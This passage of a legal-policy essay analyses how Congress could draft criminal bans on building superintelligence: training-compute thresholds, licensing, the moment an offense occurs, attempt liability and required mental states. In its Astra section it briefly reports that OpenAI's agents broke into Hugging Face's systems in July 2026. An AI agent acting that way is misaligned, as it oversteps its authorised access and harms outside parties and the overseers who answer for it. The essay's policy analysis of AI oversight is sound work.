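Drafters can avoid words like "greatly" by making the crime depend on how much computing the developer used in training, or on whether the government had licensed the work, rather than on what the system can do. A jury should usually be able to answer either question from the developer's own records.

### Counting operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a token is a small piece of text, such as a short word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. It then works backward through the model to calculate how the parameter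 should change, which takes about four more.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Investigators could check this figure against the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the chips in a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 35,000 chips would finish the run in about 100 days. A developer who claimed to have used a tenth as much computing would have to explain how it used the chips for the other 90 days.

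The two methods can give different totals. To save memory, engineers often have the chips repeat the first part of the calculation instead of storing its results. This raises the multiplier from 6 to about 8 and the total to 1.6 × 10^26. The statute would have to specify whether repeated operations count.

A careless drafter could also count the wrong parameters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations if it counts all the parameters and 3.3 × 10^24 if it counts only those in use. The smaller figure is close to the number of operations the chips actually performed. If a statute set the limit at 10^25 and copied the formula without the word "active", it would make training this model a crime even though the actual computation was below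 the limit.

### Existing thresholds

Three enacted laws use training compute to decide which developers have safety duties: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed a similar limit in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which lapsed. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a much lower limit in their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

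| Law or proposal | Training operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Developer must notify the European Commission and manage serious risks |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties, heaviest for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar duties from January 2027 |
| U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 | More than 10^26 | Officials could review the model and block its release |
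| Sanders-Casar bill | 10^25 or more | Temporary halt to development |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Same draft | 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |

The trillion-parameter run would exceed every limit in the table, but none of the three enacted laws makes exceeding its limit a crime. California can impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

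In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is only presumed to have the most advanced capabilities, and its developer may argue that it doesn't. A criminal law that copied this rule would bring back the dispute over capabilities that drafters hoped to avoid. It would also probably be unconstitutional in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in *Francis v. Franklin* (1985) that jurors can't be told to presume an element of a crime unless the defendant disproves it. To get a clear threshold, Congress would have to make the training compute itself the element.

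Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. Under a national law based on this draft, a developer could go to prison for repeating work that other companies had published.

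Their draft also forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips running at half speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. A drafter could make keeping too many chips a separate offense, which would be easier to prove than a training total because an inspector can count the chips.

### What goes into the total

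Training now has several stages, so a compute limit is only as clear as the rule for adding up the operations in each. Suppose a developer trains a 1-trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because the computer doesn't have to work backward through the model as it does in training. The attempts total 6 trillion tokens, and the developer trains the model on the best third of them.

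| What the law counts | Total operations | Under a limit of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 9 × 10^25 | Legal |
| Plus training on the best attempts | 1.02 × 10^26 | Illegal |
| Plus writing all the attempts | 1.14 × 10^26 | Illegal |

California's law counts the compute used in the original training and in later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". It doesn't specify whether reinforcement learning includes attempts the developer discards. A company unsure whether it has to publish safety plans can publish them anyway, but under a criminal ban it could resolve the doubt only by giving up the training run.

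The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for training another. A developer that generates the data itself can measure this computing, but one that buys the data may have no way to learn how much the seller used. A criminal law could fairly count only the computing that the defendant carried out or ordered.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", is harder to handle because even an accurate total can be a poor guide to the student's abilities. A student with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs only 6 × 10^24 operations, but it may acquire many of the abilities of a teacher trained with 20 times as many operations. If the law added the teacher's training to the student's total, a hobbyist who trained a tiny model on a chatbot's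 answers would exceed the limit. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered a model distilled from another covered model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely.

A criminal law also needs a minimum for fine-tuning, so that it doesn't cover people who make small changes to someone else's model. U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 defined a developer as anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model and set no minimum, so it included a student who spent $50 adjusting one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

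The same guidelines let companies estimate their training compute with a margin of error of 30 percent, so an honest estimate of 9 × 10^25 could describe a run that actually used 1.1 × 10^26. The statute could prescribe one method of counting and make its result conclusive, which would be fair to defendants even if the result differed slightly from the compute actually used. Drafters would still need a rule against splitting one run into several smaller ones.

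### What the number misses

A fixed compute limit covers less of the danger as researchers learn to train better models with the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.3 × 10^25 operations after two years, and 10^24 after about four and a half. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023 and is uncertain, but even a much slower rate would eventually make a fixed limit ineffective.

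Among the leading companies' models, more training compute has not always meant a more capable model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train the original GPT-4, released in 2023. DeepSeek-R1, released less than two years later, was much better at mathematics with about a fifth as much training compute. Epoch AI also judged that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. If so, a compute limit set between those two amounts would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.

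Training compute also leaves out the computing used to run a model afterwards. Many recent models solve harder problems when they have more time, so a customer who spends heavily on running a lawful model may get abilities from it that its developer never saw.

Congress could lower the compute limit on a published schedule, for example to 10^26 in 2027 and 5 × 10^25 in 2028. Developers would have years of notice, and judges would not have to interpret the limit. But Congress would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. For this reason, Scher and colleagues don't rely on the number alone. Their draft agreement lets members change the limits and also restricts research, which brings back the problem of defining research.

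A compute limit can also cover systems that nobody fears. A company might someday use 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather. U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 addressed this by also requiring a covered model to be either "broadly capable, general-purpose" and able to do a variety of tasks, or designed for sensitive fields such as biology or cyber operations. That would exclude the weather model, but it would also let defense lawyers argue about what "broadly capable" means, the kind of dispute a numerical limit was supposed to avoid.

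### How nuclear law does it

Sanders and Casar chose nuclear weapons as their comparison, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 shows how a ban and a licensing system can work together. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device "utilizing atomic energy" whose principal purpose is use as, or development of, a weapon, a weapon prototype or a weapon test device. It forbids private persons to knowingly take part in developing one, or to make, acquire or possess one. Prosecutors don't have to show how large the explosion would be, or even that the device would work well.

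The legal definition of a nuclear weapon is clear mostly because of physics. Fission leaves traces that an expert can identify, and the materials are rare. Defining superintelligence as "a system whose principal purpose is to exceed human ability" would follow the same form without similar physical evidence to rely on. A company could avoid the definition by saying, perhaps truthfully, that its purpose was to sell software.

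The Act also requires a license to build, own or operate a nuclear reactor or a plant that produces material such as plutonium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides by rule which equipment needs one. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets these prison terms:

| Offense | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| Willfully building or operating an unlicensed facility | Up to 10 years |
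| The same, with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Any term up to life |
| Other willful violations of the Act or certain rules | Up to 2 years |
| The same, with that hostile intent | Up to 20 years |

The 20-year maximum in Sanders and Casar's bill is shorter than the 25-year minimum for building an atomic weapon, so their claim that it resembles the nuclear penalties is wrong for the central nuclear crime. The bill's maximum is also twice the maximum for running an unlicensed reactor without hostile intent. The sponsors may have had in mind a separate federal law that sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program, but that law covers a much narrower group of people than AI developers.

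The U.S. Code also contains a rule similar to the bill's "could lead to". An employee of a company that builds a reactor commits a crime by knowingly and willfully violating a safety rule if the violation "could have resulted" in significant damage to a basic component. The jury has to imagine an accident that didn't happen, but it starts from a specific broken rule and a specific part of the reactor, and the statute defines "basic component". The word "could" would be safer in an AI bill if drafters tied it to something as definite.

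### What a license changes at trial

If Congress made it a crime to train a model above a stated size without a license, the prosecution would have to prove the size of the run and the absence of a license. The jury would not have to decide whether the model was a superintelligence. Officials would decide before training whether the planned system was too dangerous. They could take months, order tests and consult experts, and if they made a mistake, the developer would lose a project rather than spend 20 years in prison.

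The Sanders-Casar bill would require this decision before development begins. U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 would have applied later, when a company wanted to release a model. The company would have tested the model and submitted the results, and officials would have had 90 days to finish any review they began. If they blocked the release, they would have had to explain why, and the company could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. A prosecutor could easily show that a company had released a model after receiving an order blocking its release.

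A developer who was wrongly refused a license would usually have to sue rather than train the model anyway and contest the refusal at a criminal trial. In *Poulos v. New Hampshire* (1953), a city council had arbitrarily refused a Jehovah's Witness a license to hold religious services in a park. He held them anyway, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he could have gone to court first. This rule would keep the dispute over whether the model is dangerous out of the criminal case, but it would be harsh if the lawsuit took longer than the company could survive without a new model.

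If training counts as speech, the licensing standard still has to be reasonably clear. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a civil rights leader who had marched without a permit, because the law gave officials almost unlimited discretion over permits. The judges in the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion raised a similar objection to licenses for publishing encryption code. If training is only an industrial process, Congress would have more freedom but would still need to give officials some principle to follow.

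Licensing also depends on officials knowing which systems are safe. Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including regulators, knows this, and they prefer to halt the most advanced work. On their view, a licensing office would either refuse every serious application or approve some that it didn't understand. S. 5616 avoided part of this difficulty by having officials compare what a person could do with and without the model. The comparison covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, so a model that was dangerous in some other way would have passed.

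### The paperwork objection

Supporters of a ban may dislike a licensing offense because they want the law to condemn people for putting human survival at risk, and "training without a license" sounds like failing to file a form. An unlicensed company that trained a harmless model would also be guilty of the same crime as one that nearly lost control of a dangerous model. A licensed company would not be guilty of that crime, even if its model turned out to be more dangerous than an unlicensed company's.

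Nuclear law partly answers this objection by punishing unlicensed activity much less severely than offenses involving a bomb. Congress could do the same for AI by setting a maximum sentence of five years in prison for an unlicensed training run, and 20 years if the developer went ahead after officials had refused permission or if the model broke into outside computers. Prosecutors could prove either of those facts without defining superintelligence.

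Congress would not avoid the vagueness problem by using the term "superintelligence" only to impose a longer prison sentence. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a jury must find almost any fact that raises the maximum sentence, so prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was a superintelligence. Congress could set a single maximum of 20 years and let the judge consider how dangerous the model was when choosing a sentence. American law generally allows this, but one judge would then decide the most disputed fact in the case under a lower standard of proof.

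### Writing landmarks into a law

Two abortion cases show how physical landmarks can strengthen a criminal ban. Nebraska had made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, for a doctor to deliver a living fetus, "or a substantial portion thereof", into the vagina to perform a procedure that would kill it. Legislators were targeting a method in which the doctor removes the fetus largely intact. In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it had no exception for the woman's health and its wording also covered the most common method of second-trimester abortion, in which a doctor may pull out an arm or a leg first.

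Congress passed a federal ban in 2003 with more exact wording. It applied only if the doctor delivered the living fetus until its entire head was outside the woman's body or, if it came feet first, until any part of its trunk past the navel was outside, and then performed a separate act that killed it. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld this law, again by five votes to four. It rejected the vagueness claim because the anatomical landmarks gave doctors an objective standard, and because the law required both a separate act and a guilty state of mind. According to the Court's summary, published by FindLaw, the law covered only doctors who intended both steps from the outset, so a doctor who passed a landmark by accident committed no crime.

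The comparison is limited because the Court in *Stenberg* struck down the law for its breadth and missing health exception, and did not rule that "substantial portion" was too vague. Better drafting also doesn't fully explain the different result, since the federal law had no health exception either and Justice Samuel Alito had replaced Justice Sandra Day O'Connor between the two decisions. But the later ruling on vagueness still strongly supports a law that replaces "substantial" with a place on the body.

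The closest equivalent in AI training is an event that the developer's computers record, most simply the moment when the running total of operations passes a stated number. Drafters could also require a separate act, as Congress did in 2003. For example, a law against recursive self-improvement could forbid a developer to train a model past 10^26 operations and then give it permission to change the code that trains another model of that size. The logs would show the total and the access settings would show the permission, so proving either would not require deciding whether the model "greatly accelerates" research.

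An operation count is a weaker landmark than the navel. A doctor can see the navel, and it will be in the same place in 20 years. A developer has to calculate the count under a rule the legislature wrote, and 10^26 operations will train a more capable model each year as training becomes more efficient. A rule based on access permissions may stay useful for longer, because giving one model control over another's training will mean roughly the same thing even then.

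### What certainty costs

The federal abortion law also shows that a statute can define a crime by a clear landmark and still let people reach the same outcome legally. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Gonzales*, objected that the law would not save a single fetus, because it banned only one method and doctors could use another. The majority itself suggested that a doctor could comply by giving an injection that killed the fetus before delivery.

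Suppose the law made it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. One company trains a weak model with 2 × 10^26, and another uses a better method to build a model with 5 × 10^24 that can hack into power stations. The first company's executives could go to prison, while the second company's would have committed no crime. A law that banned dangerous abilities instead would come closer to the harm its drafters feared, but they would have to persuade a court that a developer could tell in advance what the law covered.

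American courts tolerate a poor fit between a law and its purpose much more readily than they tolerate vagueness. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that kept opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, though it thought the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases. Courts would review a compute limit just as leniently, unless training counts as speech. Drafters therefore have a strong legal reason to define the crime by compute, even if compute is a poor guide to danger.

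Lawmakers could improve the fit by setting the compute limit low and granting licenses freely. A limit of 10^24 operations would catch the company with the better method, or at least make it describe its plans to an official first. It would also require universities and small companies whose models pose no special danger to apply for licenses, and any that trained without applying would commit the same crime as a company hiding a superintelligence.

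## Fixing the moment at which the crime is committed

Investigators can look up the date a developer started training without a license. If the crime is building a model with a forbidden ability, there may be no obvious date, because developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it after training. A finished model can also gain abilities later if someone else connects it to new tools, finds a prompt that brings out a skill nobody had noticed, or trains a copy of it further.

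Suppose a company starts a training run on 1 March, and the run passes 10^26 operations on 10 May. On 2 June the model becomes able to break into well-protected computers, though nobody has tested for that. A test reveals the ability on 20 June, and the company keeps using the model through July. A statute could place the crime at any of these five moments.

| Moment of the crime | Date | What the prosecution has to prove |
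|---|---|---|
| Starting the run | 1 March | The start, plus the planned size of the run or the ability it was likely to produce |
| Crossing a threshold | 10 May | The number of operations |
| First having a model with the ability | 2 June | The ability, and that the company had the model by then |
| Learning of the ability | 20 June | The ability, who knew about it, and when |
| Failing to stop after learning | July | The ability, the knowledge, and what the company did next |

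A law that applies from the start of a training run could prevent the danger altogether. If the crime depends on the size of the run, the company has good notice, because it knows how large a run it has planned. If the crime depends on what the model will be able to do, both the company and the prosecutor have only a forecast. A company could also plan a small run and keep extending it, so drafters should treat every extension as part of the same run.

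By 10 May the company has a running total and can stop before it reaches the limit. The threshold could also be a test score. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a statute could require them to test one each time the compute doubles. If the checkpoint from 25 May fails a hacking test and the one from 8 June passes, the prosecution can prove only that the model gained the ability between those dates. That is enough for a conviction unless the law took effect in the same period.

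The third moment is the harshest, because the company has no warning on 2 June. It would be even harsher on outsiders if the company had published the model and a stranger's program gave it the new ability. Thousands of people with a copy on their laptops would then commit the crime at the same instant, some without knowing it. S. 5493 reportedly requires recklessness, so prosecutors would at least have to show that a holder saw a serious risk.

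The company finally has full notice on 20 June, but if learning of the ability completes the crime, the company can no longer avoid committing it. An engineer would incriminate her employer by reading a test result, which would give other companies a strong reason not to test. Whether the law can punish them for deliberately failing to test depends on the state of mind it requires.

A company that carries on in July does so knowingly and by choice. The drawback is that by then someone may have stolen the model, or it may have done damage on its own. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing in July 2026, and a duty that began only when the company knew would have required nothing of it during that time.

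Congress could use two of these moments, making it one crime to train past a compute limit without a license and another to fail to stop after learning that a model has a forbidden ability. The second crime would also cover small models that turn out to be dangerous.

### Duties that people don't know about

A crime of failing to stop punishes people for not acting. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lambert v. California* (1957). Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police after more than five days in the city, and each day of failing to register was a separate offense. Virginia Lambert had lived there for over seven years and had been convicted of forgery. She offered to prove that she had never heard of the rule, but the trial court refused to consider this. It fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

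The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the city had to prove that Lambert knew, or probably knew, of the duty and then failed to comply. He emphasized that she had been "wholly passive", that nothing about living in a city would prompt someone to ask about registration, and that she got no chance to register once she learned of the rule. He contrasted the ordinance with registration laws for businesses, which resemble licensing.

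Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented in *Lambert*, objecting that American law was full of crimes people could commit without knowing the rule, and that the Constitution draws no line between forbidding an act and requiring one. He predicted, largely correctly, that the decision would remain an isolated exception. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Court declined to apply *Lambert* to people with unregistered hand grenades, because nobody would be surprised to learn that having one is not an innocent act. In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), it acknowledged that it had given *Lambert* limited application.

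A large laboratory would therefore get almost no help from *Lambert*. It knows Congress is trying to regulate its business, and training a model is not passive. Someone who downloaded a free model to summarize her email would have a better argument if the law required every holder to register or delete it. But *Lambert* protects people who don't know about a legal duty, and what she doesn't know may instead be a fact, that her copy can now break into computers. Congress could deal with both kinds of ignorance by starting the duty when she receives a notice that names the model and giving her time to delete it.

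### Attempt and conspiracy

Sanders and Casar also want to punish failed attempts. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress has to prohibit attempts in each statute where it wants them punished.

To prove an attempt, federal prosecutors usually have to show that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it. Recklessness might be enough to convict a developer who had built a forbidden system, but to convict one who hadn't, prosecutors would have to prove that it was trying to build one.

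For an attempt conviction, many courts follow the Model Penal Code, a draft by legal scholars, which requires a step that strongly confirms the defendant's criminal purpose. In *United States v. Jackson* (1977), the Second Circuit upheld the attempted robbery convictions of men who had gone to a Brooklyn bank with sawed-off shotguns and handcuffs but had not robbed it. The court gave more weight to what the men had already done than to what remained to be done.

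This approach helps prosecutors, since nobody knows how much work remains before superintelligence. But a company that buys 100,000 chips may just want to build its next chatbot, so the purchase is weaker evidence of criminal intent than bringing shotguns and handcuffs to a bank. Stronger evidence would be a written plan to have models design their successors until one outperforms people at everything, followed by a run that gives a model control of the training code.

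A developer charged with attempt couldn't escape conviction by showing that the plan would never have worked. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the Third Circuit held that prosecutors could prove an attempt to steal trade secrets about an anticancer drug without proving that the documents involved contained real secrets. In a superintelligence case, prosecutors would still have to show that the developer was trying to build something that met the statute's definition, so a vague definition would make the attempt charge vague too.

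Prosecutors could charge a conspiracy even earlier, before anyone buys a chip. Under the general federal statute, people commit this crime when they agree to commit another federal crime and one of them does something to carry out the agreement. That act can be legal, such as renting an office. The maximum sentence for conspiring to commit a felony is five years. Executives of the same company can conspire with each other. Conspirators generally have to intend the forbidden result, however, and executives who sincerely agree to stop as soon as a test shows the forbidden ability haven't agreed to build a system that has it.

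### Announcing an aim

Prosecutors would look for evidence of purpose in companies' own statements. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not bar prosecutors from using a defendant's words to prove motive or intent.

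The announcement probably wouldn't be enough on its own to prove purpose. A company may use "superintelligence" more loosely than the statute does, and Executive Order 14434 instructs federal agencies to use nearly the same term for ordinary AI. A statement from before the ban also shows only what the company wanted when building superintelligence was legal. If its executives repeated the goal to investors after the ban took effect and then started their largest training run, a jury could reasonably infer purpose. Prosecutors would need separate evidence of purpose for an engineer who merely worked there.

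Opinions about what a model can do are weaker evidence of purpose. Greg Brockman's remark that Astra might count as artificial general intelligence helps show what he believed about a finished model, but not what he had set out to build. Warnings are weaker evidence still. In the report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of current AI development. That prediction does not prove that he wanted a catastrophe.

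### Models that exist when the law takes effect

If Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) is right that AI already in use has the forbidden traits, a ban on possession could apply to many companies and their customers as soon as it took effect. The ex post facto rule would protect them from punishment for training or downloading the models before then, but probably not for keeping them afterward.

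The closest precedent is *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Georgia's seizure of alcohol that its owner had bought legally. Sig Samuels bought his whisky, wine and beer before 1915, Georgia banned keeping alcohol at home in 1917, and a deputy sheriff seized the collection in 1922. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that the law was not ex post facto, because it penalized people for continuing to possess alcohol after the law passed. He also held that Georgia owed Samuels no compensation. Justice Pierce Butler dissented, arguing that destroying one man's lawful private supply did nothing to suppress the liquor trade.

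Samuels was suing to get his property back and the state had not prosecuted him, so a developer facing 20 years in prison could argue that the case is weak precedent for punishment on that scale. But Taft's reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. Another difference is that Samuels had five years to get rid of his collection, while the owner of a newly banned model might have had one day.

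An earlier Georgia law, which limited private supplies of alcohol, gave more warning. The state approved it on 18 November 1915, and it took effect 165 days later, on 1 May 1916. On 10 June, a man named Barbour had more than a gallon of wine. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Barbour v. Georgia* (1919), presuming that he had acquired the wine after the law's approval, when he had notice that keeping it would become a crime. A court could similarly hold that anyone who downloads a model after Congress passes a ban, but before it takes effect, has had fair notice.

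Gun law offers closer precedents for a registration or surrender period. In 1968, Congress gave owners of unregistered machine guns and some other weapons 30 days to register them. In December 2018, federal officials classified bump stocks, attachments that help a rifle fire rapidly, as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court rejected that classification in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) because bump stocks didn't meet the statute's definition, but it didn't object to the length of the period.

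In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't punish people for failing to register a weapon if registering it would have meant admitting to a crime. The law that created the 1968 registration period therefore barred prosecutors from using what owners wrote on the forms as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offenses. Under an AI ban, individuals who report a forbidden model would need similar protection, but companies would not, because they have no right against self-incrimination.

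Surrender works less well for software, because someone can hand in a model and keep a copy. The department could ask customers to declare in writing that they have deleted every copy, and Congress could punish false declarations. The original developer should keep its copy under guard, because officials may need to examine it.

Training runs already in progress need a separate rule. Because the pause in S. 5493 would start at once, a company partway through a large run could be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. Even a few days' delay would help, because engineers who regularly save checkpoints can stop a run without losing much work. The statute should also specify whether earlier operations count toward a limit. Suppose a company performs 9 × 10^25 operations before the law takes effect and 2 × 10^25 afterwards. *Samuels* suggests that Congress could punish the company for passing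 10^26, since it chose to continue under the new law.

### How long OpenAI took

A developer who discovers that a model has a forbidden ability needs enough time to respond. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its unreleased model Astra after running its own tests, and it published the dates of the main steps. The company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

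| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the first finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level | 0 |
| 7 August | Published the finding, paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls, and extended its monitoring | 1 |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra tasks were still on hold | 12 |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back | 22 |
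| 1 September | Announced that it believed Astra met the Critical level | 26 |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with limits on its cyber abilities | 28 |

OpenAI announced the first finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and never stopped all work on the model. It separately paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes that pause to the July incident, in which the company's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

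A prosecutor would have trouble choosing the date on which OpenAI learned what Astra could do. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had determined the model presented a Critical risk. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said only that the model "may" meet the threshold.

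Staff needed further tests to reach the firmer conclusion. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but staff worried that some of the material might have been in its training data, so they built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it found new flaws and turned them into working attacks.

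A workable trigger for a legal duty would be a stated score on a test named in the law, or a written finding by the developer's staff that the model probably has the ability in question. If the duty began only with a firm conclusion that the model had the ability, OpenAI could have gone on using Astra without restriction for 25 days after its first announcement. If the duty began whenever a developer could not rule out the ability, it would apply to far too many models, because tests can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

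These dates come from OpenAI, which had an interest in making its response look prompt. It was also following a voluntary policy that it could change. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause training. The risk that companies will weaken voluntary commitments is a good reason to put the duty in a statute.

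### A duty to stop, report and secure

A statute could give developers three deadlines, all counted from the trigger.

| Duty | Deadline | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 24 hours | End training and use of the model, except for safety tests on isolated computers |
| Report | 72 hours | Tell the department what the tests showed, where the copies are and who can use them |
| Secure | 30 days | Move every copy it controls to isolated, monitored computers and keep it there until the department decides what to do |

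The first deadline is realistic for a large company, since OpenAI announced its pause the day after its first finding. By 18 August it also expected staff to pause an activity if its monitoring system flagged a likely serious security violation and they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The exception for tests matters because a complete freeze would stop the developer from finding out how dangerous the model is. The statute should forbid any other use from the moment of the trigger, so that a company can't spend the 24 hours exploiting the model.

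Reporting within three days also seems feasible. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, so the largest companies will need a reporting system anyway.

Securing a model takes longer. Twelve days after the first finding, OpenAI was still moving work to safer systems, and it needed another ten days to restart the large run. A three-person company would have fewer copies to move but probably no security staff, so the department could offer to hold its model. A developer that has already published a model can't retrieve every copy, so its duty should be to secure the copies it controls and warn the people it knows have others.

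At trial, the prosecution would have to prove that the trigger occurred, that the defendant knew about it and that the defendant missed the deadline, relying mostly on test results, messages and access logs. Its case would be simpler if the department had already ordered the developer to disconnect or disable the model, because a developer who ignored a written order could hardly claim to have had no notice.

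If this were the only offense, a company could deliberately build a superintelligence, report it within 72 hours and go unpunished. So Congress would need to keep unlicensed training as a separate crime. It should also protect people who report only from having the report used against them, so that prosecutors can still charge them on independent evidence.

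## What the developer must have known or intended

If a law orders developers to stop once they know that a model is dangerous, a company might decide not to find out. Whether that would protect the company depends on the mental state (mens rea) that Congress requires for a conviction. That choice also affects a vagueness challenge, because a law that punishes only people who understood what they were doing is less likely to convict someone who misread the law.

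### Five standards and one training run

American drafters usually start from the Model Penal Code, which defines four states of mind:

- Purpose: the defendant consciously aims to do the forbidden thing or cause the forbidden result.
- Knowledge: the defendant is aware of the facts that matter and practically certain of the result.
- Recklessness: the defendant consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
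- Negligence: the defendant fails to notice a risk of that kind, which is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.

Under a fifth standard, strict liability, prosecutors don't have to prove any state of mind. The Code allows this only for minor offenses that carry no prison term.

Suppose a law forbids anyone to take part in training a model that can carry out an AI research project, from choosing the question to checking the result, without human direction. A company trains a model that turns out to have this ability. The founder wanted it to. The chief scientist only wanted a better coding assistant, but she was practically certain, from results with smaller models, that the run would produce the ability. The head of training had read an internal forecast of a 30 percent chance that it would, and he went ahead without checking further. A product manager had received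 the same results as the chief scientist but never thought about what they meant, though any competent manager would have. A technician replaced faulty chips and had no reason to suspect anything.

| What the law requires | Who is guilty |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The founder |
| Knowledge | The founder and the chief scientist |
| Recklessness | Those two and the head of training |
| Negligence | Those three and the product manager |
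| Strict liability | All five |

The founder is guilty under every standard, even if he thought success unlikely, because under the Code proof of purpose satisfies any lesser requirement. A law that required purpose would not cover the chief scientist, even though she understood better than anyone what the run would produce. A law that required knowledge would cover her but few others, since people who build something new are seldom practically certain how it will turn out. A negligence standard could convict too many people, because a jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer would notice in a field whose experts disagree about the warning signs.

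### When the statute is silent

When Congress leaves the required state of mind out of a criminal law, courts usually presume that a serious crime requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found that Harold Staples had a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun under federal law. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he had it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew what the gun could do. It gave weight to the long tradition of lawful gun ownership and to the penalty of up to 10 years in prison.

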